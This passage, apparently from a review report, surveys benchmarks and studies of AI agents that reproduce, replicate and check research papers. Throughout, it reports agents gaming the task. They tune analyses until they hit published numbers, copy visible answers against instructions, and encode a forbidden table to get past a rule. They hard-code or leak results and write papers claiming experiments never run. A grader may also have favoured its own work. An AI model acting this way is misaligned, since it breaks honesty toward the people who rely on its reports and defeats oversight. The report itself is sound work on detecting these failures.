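An agent can also reach the published answer without copying it. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical package that produces a treatment effect of 0.12 (p = 0.08), while the paper reports 0.18 (p = 0.03). The difference between the two estimates is smaller than either standard error, which the p-values imply are about 0.07 and 0.08. But the published effect is 50% larger, and only the published effect is statistically significant.

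An agent can close the gap between its estimate and the expected answer in many ways. Suppose it can include or leave out income as a control variable, keep or drop people who rushed through the survey, and measure the outcome with one question or an average of three. Each choice is defensible, and together they give eight versions of the analysis, whose estimates might be 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.18. The agent could also change how it groups observations when calculating the standard error, which would change the p-value but not the estimate.

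An honest report of the eight analyses would show that the released code gives 0.12, that reasonable alternatives range from 0.09 to 0.18, and that only one analysis reaches the published value. This would make the published estimate look rather fragile. An agent told to select the closest result from the same eight analyses would report 0.18 and call the finding reproduced.

Trying alternatives can be legitimate, because it can reveal why the numbers differ. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, give an example from their agent Artisan, which writes scripts that recreate the tables in software engineering papers. One paper reported p-values adjusted for multiple tests, but the released code saved the p-values before adjusting them. Artisan submitted the unadjusted values, learned that they didn't match, looked again and added the adjustment. This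 change was justified because the paper reports adjusted values. An auditor should disclose such a correction and report that the released code doesn't produce the table.

SocSci-Repro-Bench doesn't measure how often agents would search for 0.18 in this way, because none of its reproducible tasks has such a gap. Its ten impossible tasks test for a different failure, which is inventing or copying an answer.

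An agent may also report results selectively. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a companion study in which confirmatory wording raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. According to the post, the agent kept its statistical analysis the same but changed which results it reported. However, the post is a secondhand summary, and its account of SocSci-Repro-Bench mixes the conditions with and without the paper.

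### Agents that disregard their own evidence

Agents may also stick to an answer when they haven't seen a published number. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems such as identifying the metals dissolved in a simulated solution or working out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements. The study covered eight scientific domains and more than 25,000 runs, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

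The researchers labelled each step in a sample of the runs by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief. They then traced how the steps depended on each other.

| Pattern in the agent's reasoning | Share of sampled runs |
|---|---|
| Gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
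| Revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% is the share of the 619 runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The 26% also doesn't mean that agents failed to respond to contrary evidence the other 74% of the time, since an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise.

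Agents also sometimes ignored evidence and still got the right answer. They ignored it most often (82%) in tasks that mainly required following a procedure, and the best agents scored close to the maximum on some of these. The rate was lower (60%) in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, but the agents did much worse on them. An audit involves both kinds of work. Running a script is mostly procedure, while deciding why its output differs from the paper requires the agent to drop explanations that don't fit.

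Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the three models studied. On 25 runs that people checked, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other, so the labels are probably sound. A bigger limitation is that all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found a similar problem by editing the data behind biology questions. Harmless edits, such as shuffling cells and renaming genes, changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the Claude agents noticed but still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence also often left the answer unchanged. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but in most of the runs where the agent kept the original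 answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

This design gets closer to what an auditor needs to know, because it tests whether the conclusion depends on the data. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) proposes a similar test for physics, using invented universes in which the familiar law is plausible but wrong. It does not yet report finished results. A version for audits could change a number in a paper but not its data or code, then check whether the agent reports the mismatch.

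Better records might make it easier to spot when an agent is sticking to its initial view, but they may not stop it from doing so. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which an agent gives each hypothesis a probability and must link every later change to a specific piece of evidence. Across three tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have judged these hypotheses well at the start, or it may have tested them too leniently, but a person can at least use the records to investigate.

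### Hiding the answer until the reproduction is finished

The most direct remedy is to hide the published results from the agent until it finishes its own analysis. Several teams have tried this, mainly to stop agents from cheating on benchmarks.

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, asked agents to redo analyses from 20 astrophysics papers after masking the relevant values in the text. When the researchers left the values visible, some agents copied them despite instructions not to, and scored at least 15–20% higher as a result. Agents often copied after several failed attempts. After masking the values and improving the instructions, the researchers found no evidence of cheating in their final runs, but they don't show how much each change contributed.

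Masking a paper can't remove what a model already knows about it. To estimate how much the agents could answer from memory, Ye and colleagues stopped them from running code and made them guess. The seven models, all from 2025, got fewer than 9% of the answers right, so memory was a small problem for these papers. It could be a larger problem for a famous paper or a newer model.

Kohler and colleagues went further and hid the whole paper, so their agents worked from a methods description and blank tables. In early versions that showed the results, the agents often copied them. The paper and the original code were still on the same computer, so the researchers searched each agent's record for forbidden files and websites and had a language model review it. They inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which information had leaked. They separately checked for results that the agent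 had typed into its code instead of calculating.

Baek and Pradel provide the clearest evidence that checks like these matter. During development, one agent was told not to put the expected table in its script, so it wrote the table in a coded form and decoded it later. Baek and Pradel then replaced the table's digits with question marks. They also added a language model, GPT-5-mini, to reject scripts that merely copied an answer, because packages can contain the original authors' saved results.

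| Artisan (GPT-5.1), 60 tables | Valid reproductions | Scripts that copied results |
|---|---|---|
| With the check for copying | 44 | 2 |
| Without it | 27 | 21 |

In a separate test on 90 scripts, the checker caught 27 of the 30 that copied results and wrongly flagged two of the 60 that didn't. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds alone can't repair agents' reasoning, having found that the scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But they compared two simple scaffolds, neither of which was designed to hide answers or reject copied ones. A scaffold may still prevent copying even if it can't make an agent reason well.

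Artisan has a weakness as an auditor, however. Each time it submits a script, it learns which numbers match the paper and can try again. It is therefore still working toward the published table, even though it can't see it. If the table were wrong, the system would reject a correct reproduction, and the agent would have to keep trying for the wrong number. Baek and Pradel avoided this in their benchmark by correcting tables where they had found mistakes, but someone auditing a new paper has no corrected table.

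It would be safer to let the agent finish, save its script and results so that it can't alter them, and only then compare the results with the expected answer. Any later changes would go in the report as separate analyses. Kohler and colleagues' system comes close to this, since its agents get no feedback on whether their numbers match. However, an agent without the paper may struggle with a confusing package, as Codex did. Giving it the paper with the results masked could provide most of the help that the full paper would.

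All these teams measured whether agents could obtain results that were known or believed to be correct. None tested whether hiding the results from agents leads to better verdicts on papers that are wrong. It probably does, because an agent can't adjust its analysis to match a number it doesn't know.

### Separate agents and the option not to decide

Someone still has to compare the agent's results with the published ones. Giving that comparison to a second agent protects the first one's work, as long as the first never sees the expected answer. PaperRepro also separates running the code from judging the results, but didn't test whether this reduced copying.

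A separate agent can still misidentify the source of an error. After the comparison, Kohler and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original code, the new code and the mismatches, and asked it to explain each mismatch. People who checked 53 of its reports agreed that 49 described a meaningful difference between the two analyses. Of those 49, they confirmed its account of where the error came from in 33, rejected it in six and were unsure about ten. On 334 mismatches that both models judged, Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% to the reproducing agent, compared with 32.6% for GPT-5.4.

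People found this difficult too. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the same 27 cases and agreed on the source label in only 13, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often. An auditing system therefore needs to be able to answer "cannot be determined". If it has to blame either the paper or the agent, it will do so in many cases that the evidence can't settle.

Allowing an agent to answer "No Data" does not ensure that it will. SocSci-Repro-Bench allowed this answer in all three conditions, but Claude Code still gave a number in 11 of 30 cases when it had the paper. No experiment here compares the same agent with and without the option, so its benefit is unknown.

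A stricter rule would be to accept a reproduced number only with a script that calculates it from the data, and to record "cannot be determined" otherwise. Baek and Pradel already require a script that anyone can run without the agent, and their checker rejects most scripts that only copy the number. No script could calculate the figure from the missing American survey data, so an agent that copied it from the paper would have nothing valid to submit.

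## Judging whether a claim holds on new data

A training course that raised wages in one survey may not raise them in another. Checking this requires a replication, because an audit of the paper's own data can't show it. Someone then has to decide whether the new result supports the old one. Agents have also been tested on this decision, mostly with data that human replicators had already found for them.

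### How replicators reach a verdict

The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* describes the procedure. A team designs a test of a claim. Independent reviewers comment on the design, as does an author of the original paper if one agrees to. The team then preregisters its plan, putting it on record before doing the research. It runs the test on new data it collects or on existing data that the original researchers didn't use.

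A replication usually counts as successful if the effect follows the original pattern and is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. If the original paper reports that a course raises wages, a new survey showing a 3% rise with p = 0.01 meets the criterion. A 3% rise with p = 0.08 does not, and neither does a 4% fall with p = 0.01. Fixing the test in advance stops the replication team from trying several analyses and reporting the one that passes.

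Designing a test on new data takes judgement. If a 2009 study of American political behaviour used Barack Obama as its example, a replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

The criterion can also miss real effects. The SCORE replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones (their statistical power), but the effects they found were usually much smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. At the replications' median sample size of 545 participants, a test would almost never miss a true correlation of 0.25 but would miss one of 0.10 about 35% of the time.

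A very large sample creates the opposite problem. A survey of millions of workers might find a significant wage rise of 0.1%. That would meet the criterion but give little support to a claim of a 5% rise. The criterion also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of failure. Of the 274 SCORE claims, 98 showed no significant effect in the replication, while 24 showed a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern.

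Under 13 other definitions of success that SCORE applied, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest required the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, and the most generous pooled the original and new results. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examines how seven such methods, including the rule based on direction and significance, perform at SCORE's typical sample sizes. None could reliably determine whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information.

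A verdict of "unmet" therefore doesn't mean that the claim is false. This matters less for scoring an agent, provided that the agent analyses the same new data as the human team. Under a given analysis, those data either meet the criterion or don't, even if the sample is too small to reveal much about the world.

### ReplicatorBench

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 39 SCORE claims from fields such as economics, psychology, sociology and political science. In the human replications, 20 claims met the criterion and 19 did not, so an agent that always answered "met" would be right 51.3% of the time. The same strategy would always be right on CORE-Bench, where every paper reproduces.

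The work has three stages:

1. **Extraction.** The agent reads the paper and records 24 details about the claim, data, methods and results. For 19 of the studies, it also searches the web for data that could test the claim again.
2. **Generation.** The agent writes its own preregistration, sets up the software and runs the analysis.
3. **Interpretation.** The agent compares the new result with the original one and decides whether the criterion is met.

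Nguyen and colleagues supply the new data, so an agent whose web search finds nothing can still carry out the later stages, including the analysis. In the main test they also supply the replication code, which the agent has to translate into Python if it is in another language. This makes the task much easier than a replication from scratch, because the agent has most of what the human team used to reach its verdict. The agent should usually reach the same verdict if it runs the analysis faithfully and reads the output correctly.

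The table below shows the published accuracies as counts. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report with the Wilson method, which treats the 39 claims as a random sample of similar claims.

| Model (release date) | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 30 of 39 | 76.9% | 62–87% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 26 of 39 | 66.7% | 51–79% |
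| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 24 of 39 | 61.5% | 46–75% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 19 of 39 | 48.7% | 34–64% |
| Always answering "met" | 20 of 39 | 51.3% | |

GPT-5's interval lies entirely above the majority baseline of 51.3%, so it very probably does better than the baseline. The evidence for o3 is borderline, and the baseline is well inside GPT-4o's interval.

The differences between models are harder to establish. GPT-5 judged four more claims correctly than o3, a gap that chance could explain. Its lead of six claims over GPT-4o would be convincing only if GPT-5 also got every claim right that GPT-4o did. Its lead of 11 claims over GPT-5-mini is probably real.

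An earlier version of the benchmark had 19 claims, and GPT-5 was right on 15 of them (78.9%), slightly above its later score. Always answering "unmet" would have scored the same, because Nguyen and colleagues describe 15 of the 19 claims as unmet. However, the precision and recall they report for GPT-5 fit a split of 14 unmet and five met, which would put GPT-5 one claim ahead of that strategy. The same figures imply that GPT-5's four errors were all answers of "met" for claims that had failed the human replication. Four errors are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor that tended to err this way would approve findings it should question.

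### Why a successful run can end in the wrong verdict

On the 39 claims, GPT-5 scored 95.14 out of 100 for execution and o3 scored 95.18. But GPT-5 gave the wrong verdict on nine of them and o3 on 13.

The gap is less surprising given what the execution score measures. The score comes from ten checks, such as whether the agent identified the software packages, fixed file paths, loaded the data, ran the main code without errors and filled in its report. None of them tests whether the resulting numbers are right, so an agent could load the wrong dataset, run the wrong model on it and still earn full marks.

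Something similar happened when an agent translated an R script into Python. The original script loaded a file called "data_clean_5pct.rds". The agent's version crashed because it hadn't loaded any data, so the agent added a line to load "data_clean.rds". That file also existed, so the code ran to the end but gave the wrong replication result. The error message had helped the agent fix the crash, but nothing afterwards showed that it had loaded the wrong file.

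Nguyen and colleagues warn that translation can lose information and change the numbers in this way. It may still be worth doing, because all three models they tested reached better verdicts, measured by F1, with Python than with the original languages. Python avoided many installation problems, and an agent that can't run the code has little basis for a verdict.

Agents also depart from their own plans, for example by leaving out a variable or using a different procedure. Other errors come at the end, when the agent misreads correct output or fails to find the number it needs in it.

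If an agent couldn't run the code or didn't examine the output, it could call the replication inconclusive, and the benchmark counted this as an error. Some of GPT-5's errors may have been inconclusive answers, so 76.9% is a lower bound on how often it was right when it reached a verdict.

Good execution still helps. On the earlier set of 19 claims, GPT-5-mini had the lowest execution score (67.62) and gave only seven correct verdicts. But GPT-4o scored lower than o3 on execution (88.32 against 96.27) and gave more correct verdicts (13 against 11). The order of those two reversed on the 39 claims, so neither ranking is very reliable.

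The stage scores also need some caution because GPT-4o assigned them, by comparing the agents' documents with the human teams' and, for execution, by inspecting the logs. Nguyen and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human graders on 53 pieces of extracted information from six papers and found a rank correlation of 0.86. That is good agreement, but the check covered only the grading of extraction. Stage scores were lower when GPT-5 graded them. The verdict accuracies don't have this problem because they come from comparing the agent's answer with the human team's.

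### Without the code, and without the data

Nguyen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with the new data but no code, so it had to write the analysis from the paper's description. Its plans improved, apparently because it explored the data for longer before deciding what to do, but its interpretation scores and verdicts got worse. The agent now had to write working code that followed the original method, and more detailed planning did not make up for this.

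Finding the data was harder still. For 12 of the 19 studies, GPT-5, the best model at this task, found at least one of the sources that the human team had used, but it found all of them for only three. Most of its suggestions were wrong, with a precision of about 7%. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which is built for long web searches, had higher precision (25%) but found at least one source for only ten studies and all of them for two.

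The scoring was lenient enough that an agent could get credit for linking to the front page of the US Census Bureau's data site when the human team had used a particular table of county populations from it. But a different dataset that tested the claim equally well would earn nothing, because the answer key lists only the sources the human team chose. Even so, an agent that had to rely on its own search would often have started the analysis without the data it needed, so the 76.9% is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 could replicate a claim from beginning to end.

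One way to avoid the search is to predict, without testing a claim, whether it would replicate. In 2025 and 2026, the Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, ran a competition for automated methods of making these predictions. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and giving every claim a 50% chance scores 0.25.

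| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

In the first round, none of the ten teams beat 0.25. The later predictions are informative but too unreliable to replace a replication. In the third round, about four in ten of the claims that the methods rated most highly failed. These results somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy because they use each team's best model, chosen by its score in that round. The drop after the second round may be due to the change of subject, from social and behavioural science in general to health behaviour, or to the small number of claims.

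### A test with newer elections

No published ReplicatorBench scores appear to cover models released in 2026. In June, the Center for Open Science announced that Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard had accepted the benchmark, but the leaderboard has paused adding new models. GPT-5 was well over a year old by late 2026, so newer agents may do considerably better.

*How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) examines a single case from January 2026, an attempt to update a 2020 study of postal voting in California, Utah and Washington. Hall, who co-wrote the 2020 study, had Claude Code reproduce its results and add elections from 2020 to 2024, which took less than an hour. Straus then rebuilt the new dataset by hand.

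Claude Code found the new data far more successfully than the ReplicatorBench results suggest. It correctly identified when 29 of 30 California counties adopted the state's postal voting reform. Straus at first made the same mistake about the remaining county, because the official website was unclear. But Claude Code left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, and it changed the definition of turnout. These errors had little effect on the main estimate, the change in the Democratic vote share, which was 0.003 in Claude Code's version and 0.004 in Straus's. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

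The definition of universal postal voting mattered more. From 2020, California sent a ballot to every voter, including those in counties that hadn't adopted the reform. Claude Code still counted only the adopting counties, which had been correct for the original period. When Straus counted every county from 2020 onwards, the estimate rose to 0.009 and became significant at the 10% level, though not at the 5% level that SCORE used.

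The close match between 0.003 and 0.004 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates combine the old and new elections, and 1,998 of Claude Code's 2,376 observations (84%) came from the original data. Testing whether the finding holds in the new elections requires comparing the two periods. Hall's instructions asked for this comparison, but Claude Code didn't make it. Straus did, and found that the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was 0.019 lower after 2018, a difference significant at the 1% level.

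## Finding errors by reading, and what running the code adds

Straus found Claude Code's mistakes by rebuilding a dataset by hand. Doing that for a thousand papers isn't practical, and AI agents can now write that many in a few months. It takes much less work to have a language model read each paper and report its errors.

### CRED and the 99% result

From January to April 2026, Autonomous Policy Evaluation, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project at the University of Zurich, used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies around the world. Paying skilled reviewers to read them all would have cost too much, so the researchers needed automated checkers and a way to tell whether the checkers could be trusted.

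They created CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which consists of a codebook that classifies the critical errors such a paper could contain and a benchmark that measures how many of them a checker detects. Suppose a paper says it used panel data (repeated observations of the same people or places) from the US Census Bureau, ran a particular type of regression, and found that a policy raised an outcome by 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. The data source, method, estimate and p-value could each be wrong, and a good checker should report any that are.

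The main test uses papers with one known error each. By September 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had tested 80 combinations of model and settings. The first reasoning models found 30% of the errors, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July 2026. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. Combinations of several models, mostly ones with freely downloadable weights, gave especially good value.

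The 99% recall applies only to errors listed in the codebook, which is at version 0.92 and is not presented as complete. Even if recall stayed at 99% on papers with ten errors each, a checker would miss at least one error in about one in ten papers. In practice, recall falls when a paper has more than one error, although Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have not yet tested this on all the newest models.

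The false-alarm rate that goes with the 99% is unknown, because the precision test used an older model, Codex 5.5. The checkers' confidence scores don't make up for this, because they are poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 findings scored at 90% confidence would be real. The scores are too far off for an editor to rely on them when deciding which papers can skip human review.

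*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that the researchers ran an AI checker on the 1,000 generated papers. The checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, including some that invalidated the headline result. Because it flagged every paper, it can help an editor choose between them only if it rates severity correctly.

The result also complicates the benchmark. If the test papers resemble the other 1,000, a paper with "a single error" may have one known error and several unknown ones. If a checker reported the unknown ones, they would look like false alarms until an expert reviewed them.

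### Judging a study from its description

A paper can also fail because its design could never have supported its conclusion. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether language models notice this. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and kept 1,099 whose reviewers mostly agreed on the work's soundness, 641 rated high and 458 rated low. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results, and 12 models judged whether the plan was sound.

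The researchers tried two prompts. The standard one asked for a structured assessment. The strict one told the model to assume a proposal was unsound unless the idea and the design were clearly strong.

| Model (tested by May 2026) | Prompt | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | Standard | 26.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models | Strict | 80.1% | 36.2% |
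| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 64.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 28.2% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 72.2% | 66.4% |

With the standard prompt, the models on average approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. With the strict prompt, they mostly made the opposite mistake of rejecting sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. GPT-5.4 did best with the standard prompt. Its percentages imply it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 58% for an agent that approved every proposal.

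The original reviewers had read the full papers, so some low scores may reflect disappointing results that the models were not given. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models received. On average, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. All the models now have successors, for which there is no equivalent result.

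Judging merit may be even harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

ARA, Riehl and colleagues' system for rating whether a paper describes its work fully enough to redo, turns the finished paper into a graph. The nodes are the datasets, methods, experiments and results, with a supporting quotation for each. ARA then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The content score, R<sub>c</sub>, measures whether the paper describes each node in enough detail. The structural score, R<sub>s</sub>, measures whether the nodes connect, for example whether each figure traces back to a dataset. The overall score is

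R = √(R<sub>c</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>)

A paper with a content score of 0.9 and a structural score of 0.4 gets 0.6, slightly less than the simple average of 0.65. The formula makes it harder for good descriptions to make up for missing links.

Riehl and colleagues ran ARA on 213 articles from *ReScience C*, a journal that publishes reproductions of computational research, and report an accuracy of about 61% on three benchmarks. For one of these, REPRO-Bench, that figure is incompatible with the average error they report. ARA doesn't examine the code, so even a perfect version would miss errors in it.

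A paper in economic theory usually has no data or code, and its flaws lie in the argument. Cowen's post also mentions an experiment on such papers by Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University. Toda found that checking a suspected flaw takes less work with AI, but that AI can't yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to locate one. CRED's checkers look for types of error that somebody has already defined, so the CRED result is consistent with Toda's finding.

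### Reading the code against the paper

A model given both a paper and its code can look for places where the two disagree. SciCoQA, a benchmark for this task, contains 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code. The best recall on these was 46.7% (43 of 92), according to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of Stanford University slides.

Newer models do better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began by testing GPT-5.4 in two simple setups. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

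| Arrangement (GPT-5.4) | Discrepancies found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 of 92 | 5 | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents, no filtering | 69 of 92 | 24 | 75.0% | 74.2% |

A single agent tends to take a claim from the paper and search for the matching code. This can catch code that contradicts the paper or leaves out something the paper describes, but it misses code that does something the paper never mentions, because there is no claim to start from. In the second arrangement, agents also started from the code and searched the paper, which turned up 15 more real discrepancies and 19 more false alarms.

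The false alarms had two main causes. First, papers describe their methods loosely, and a loose description often fits several valid programs. An agent would imagine one of these, find that the authors had written another, and report a conflict. Second, agents that started from the code reported trivial details that no paper would include.

Liu and colleagues designed Dude to keep the extra discoveries without the extra noise. One agent checks whether the text of the paper supports the other's interpretation, and the two go back and forth for up to two rounds. Filters then remove details that don't matter to the paper. For instance, storing a model's numbers in fewer bits is central to a paper about shrinking models but trivial in most others. Liu and colleagues report that Dude beat simpler systems by up to 22.8 percentage points in recall, equivalent to 21 of the 92 discrepancies, and by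 up to 9.0 points in precision.

These precision figures are higher than a plain count would give because the researchers left out any genuine discrepancy an agent reported that wasn't among the 92. That is fairer than counting it as a false alarm, but someone has to decide which unlisted reports are genuine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped make those decisions.

Dude's agents search and read the code without running it. They could find a line that wrongly drops unemployed workers from a wage study, but they couldn't measure how much the estimate would change without that line.

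### Errors that the manuscript doesn't show

The largest comparison of reading studies with running their code comes from a community of AI agents that reviewed one another's work. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes the community, and Maier (2026) summarises the preprint in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, each with code and data. Most of the studies involved experiments on fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

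One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They therefore judged 17 of the 32 drafts correctly, barely better than chance. Their objections to the corrected versions had some basis, because the authors had disclosed the weakness instead of removing it, but the referees couldn't distinguish disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones.

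When the referees stopped working during a credit outage, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

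None of these faults was apparent from the manuscripts. The editor found them by reading the code, without running it. Measuring how much such a fault matters did require running the code. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

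A guest editor tried this on a larger scale by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' severity ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but an editor who rejected every paper with a major criticism would have been wrong about half the time. The other 175 criticisms were not all false alarms, because a criticism can be correct without changing the conclusion.

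Reading gives an auditor a list of possible problems. Rerunning the analysis with each one fixed shows which of them affect the finding, and this is probably the clearest benefit of running the code. Chen and colleagues tested the housing study this way, correcting the race variable and the city names separately.

But execution doesn't catch everything that reading does. Agents in the same community recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of statistical significance as proof of no effect. This mistake is in the wording and can occur even when the code is correct. The agents also shared blind spots because about two thirds of them ran on Claude models, so the community may have missed errors that a more varied group would have found.

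*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that audits papers written by AI agents by reading them and running their code. ReAgent first breaks the paper into claims and records the dataset, settings and reported result for each. It then finds the code for each claim, checks whether the two agree, and runs the relevant experiments. It may fix a file path or an installation problem, but it may not change the method, which prevents it from adjusting the analysis until its results match the paper's.

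The table shows what a separate check, by reading or by running the code, would probably find for some of the faults that Shen and colleagues list. None of these faults has to leave a trace in the manuscript.

| Fault | Reading the code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|
| A reported result is typed into the script | Reveals it | Gives the reported number |
| The described method is missing or never used | Reveals it | May give the reported number |
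| Test answers leak into training | Can reveal it | Gives the reported number |
| The reported performance is exaggerated | May look fine | Gives a lower number |

Rerunning the code alone would not reveal the problems in the first three papers, and only reading it might not reveal those in the fourth. Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with one checker that mainly reads and another that reproduces results, and report that ReAgent identifies these inconsistencies effectively.

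ReAgent gives each claim that needs a run one of four outcomes: matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. REPRO-Bench's scale lacks "blocked", an answer an auditor would often need. Shen and colleagues considered 188 agent-written projects and set aside 92 as impossible to verify, 79 of them because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. The remaining 96 may be more careful work than those excluded.

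Missing records are common even when the code is public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### What the logs revealed in 135 AI-written papers

Logs can reveal faults that don't show in the manuscript or the code. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, ten scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in subjects such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Most of them had worked at US national laboratories. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers with code and logs. GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions against a detailed checklist, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity.

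| Integrity defect | Papers affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of existing methods | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

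A careful reader might have spotted some of the misleading comparisons by reading the manuscript alone. Finding the three most common defects requires comparing the manuscript with the code or the records, because a false statement that the agent ran an experiment five times reads the same as a true one.

Rerunning the code would not have exposed all the errors either. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method under two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included the variants under only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. Because this program took its list of experiments from the first, it reported that 41 out of 41 were complete, even though four planned runs had never started. Rerunning the 41 experiments would not have revealed the omission, which can be found only by comparing them with the original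 plan.

The grader seems to have relied mainly on reading. Evaluation averaged about 28 minutes per submission, while the agents took more than 14 hours to produce one, so the grader can't have repeated most of the experiments. It did have a record of what happened when the agents ran their experiments, which a referee almost never has. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same papers, notes that the grader justified each checklist item in writing and pointed to the evidence. A person can therefore check its accusations.

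The pass mark was strict, since a single failed item failed a paper, but 104 papers would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the items. A bigger concern is that GPT-6 Astra, which did the grading, was also one of the nine agents being graded. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed six, Claude Opus 5.5 passed four and the other six agents passed none. GPT-6 Astra may be the most careful of the nine, or it may have graded its own work leniently. Claude Opus 5 found no fault with its own work in Wang and colleagues' test, so the grading is worth repeating with another developer's model.

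The agents were no better at checking their own work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient, for example by accepting a result despite evidence against it.

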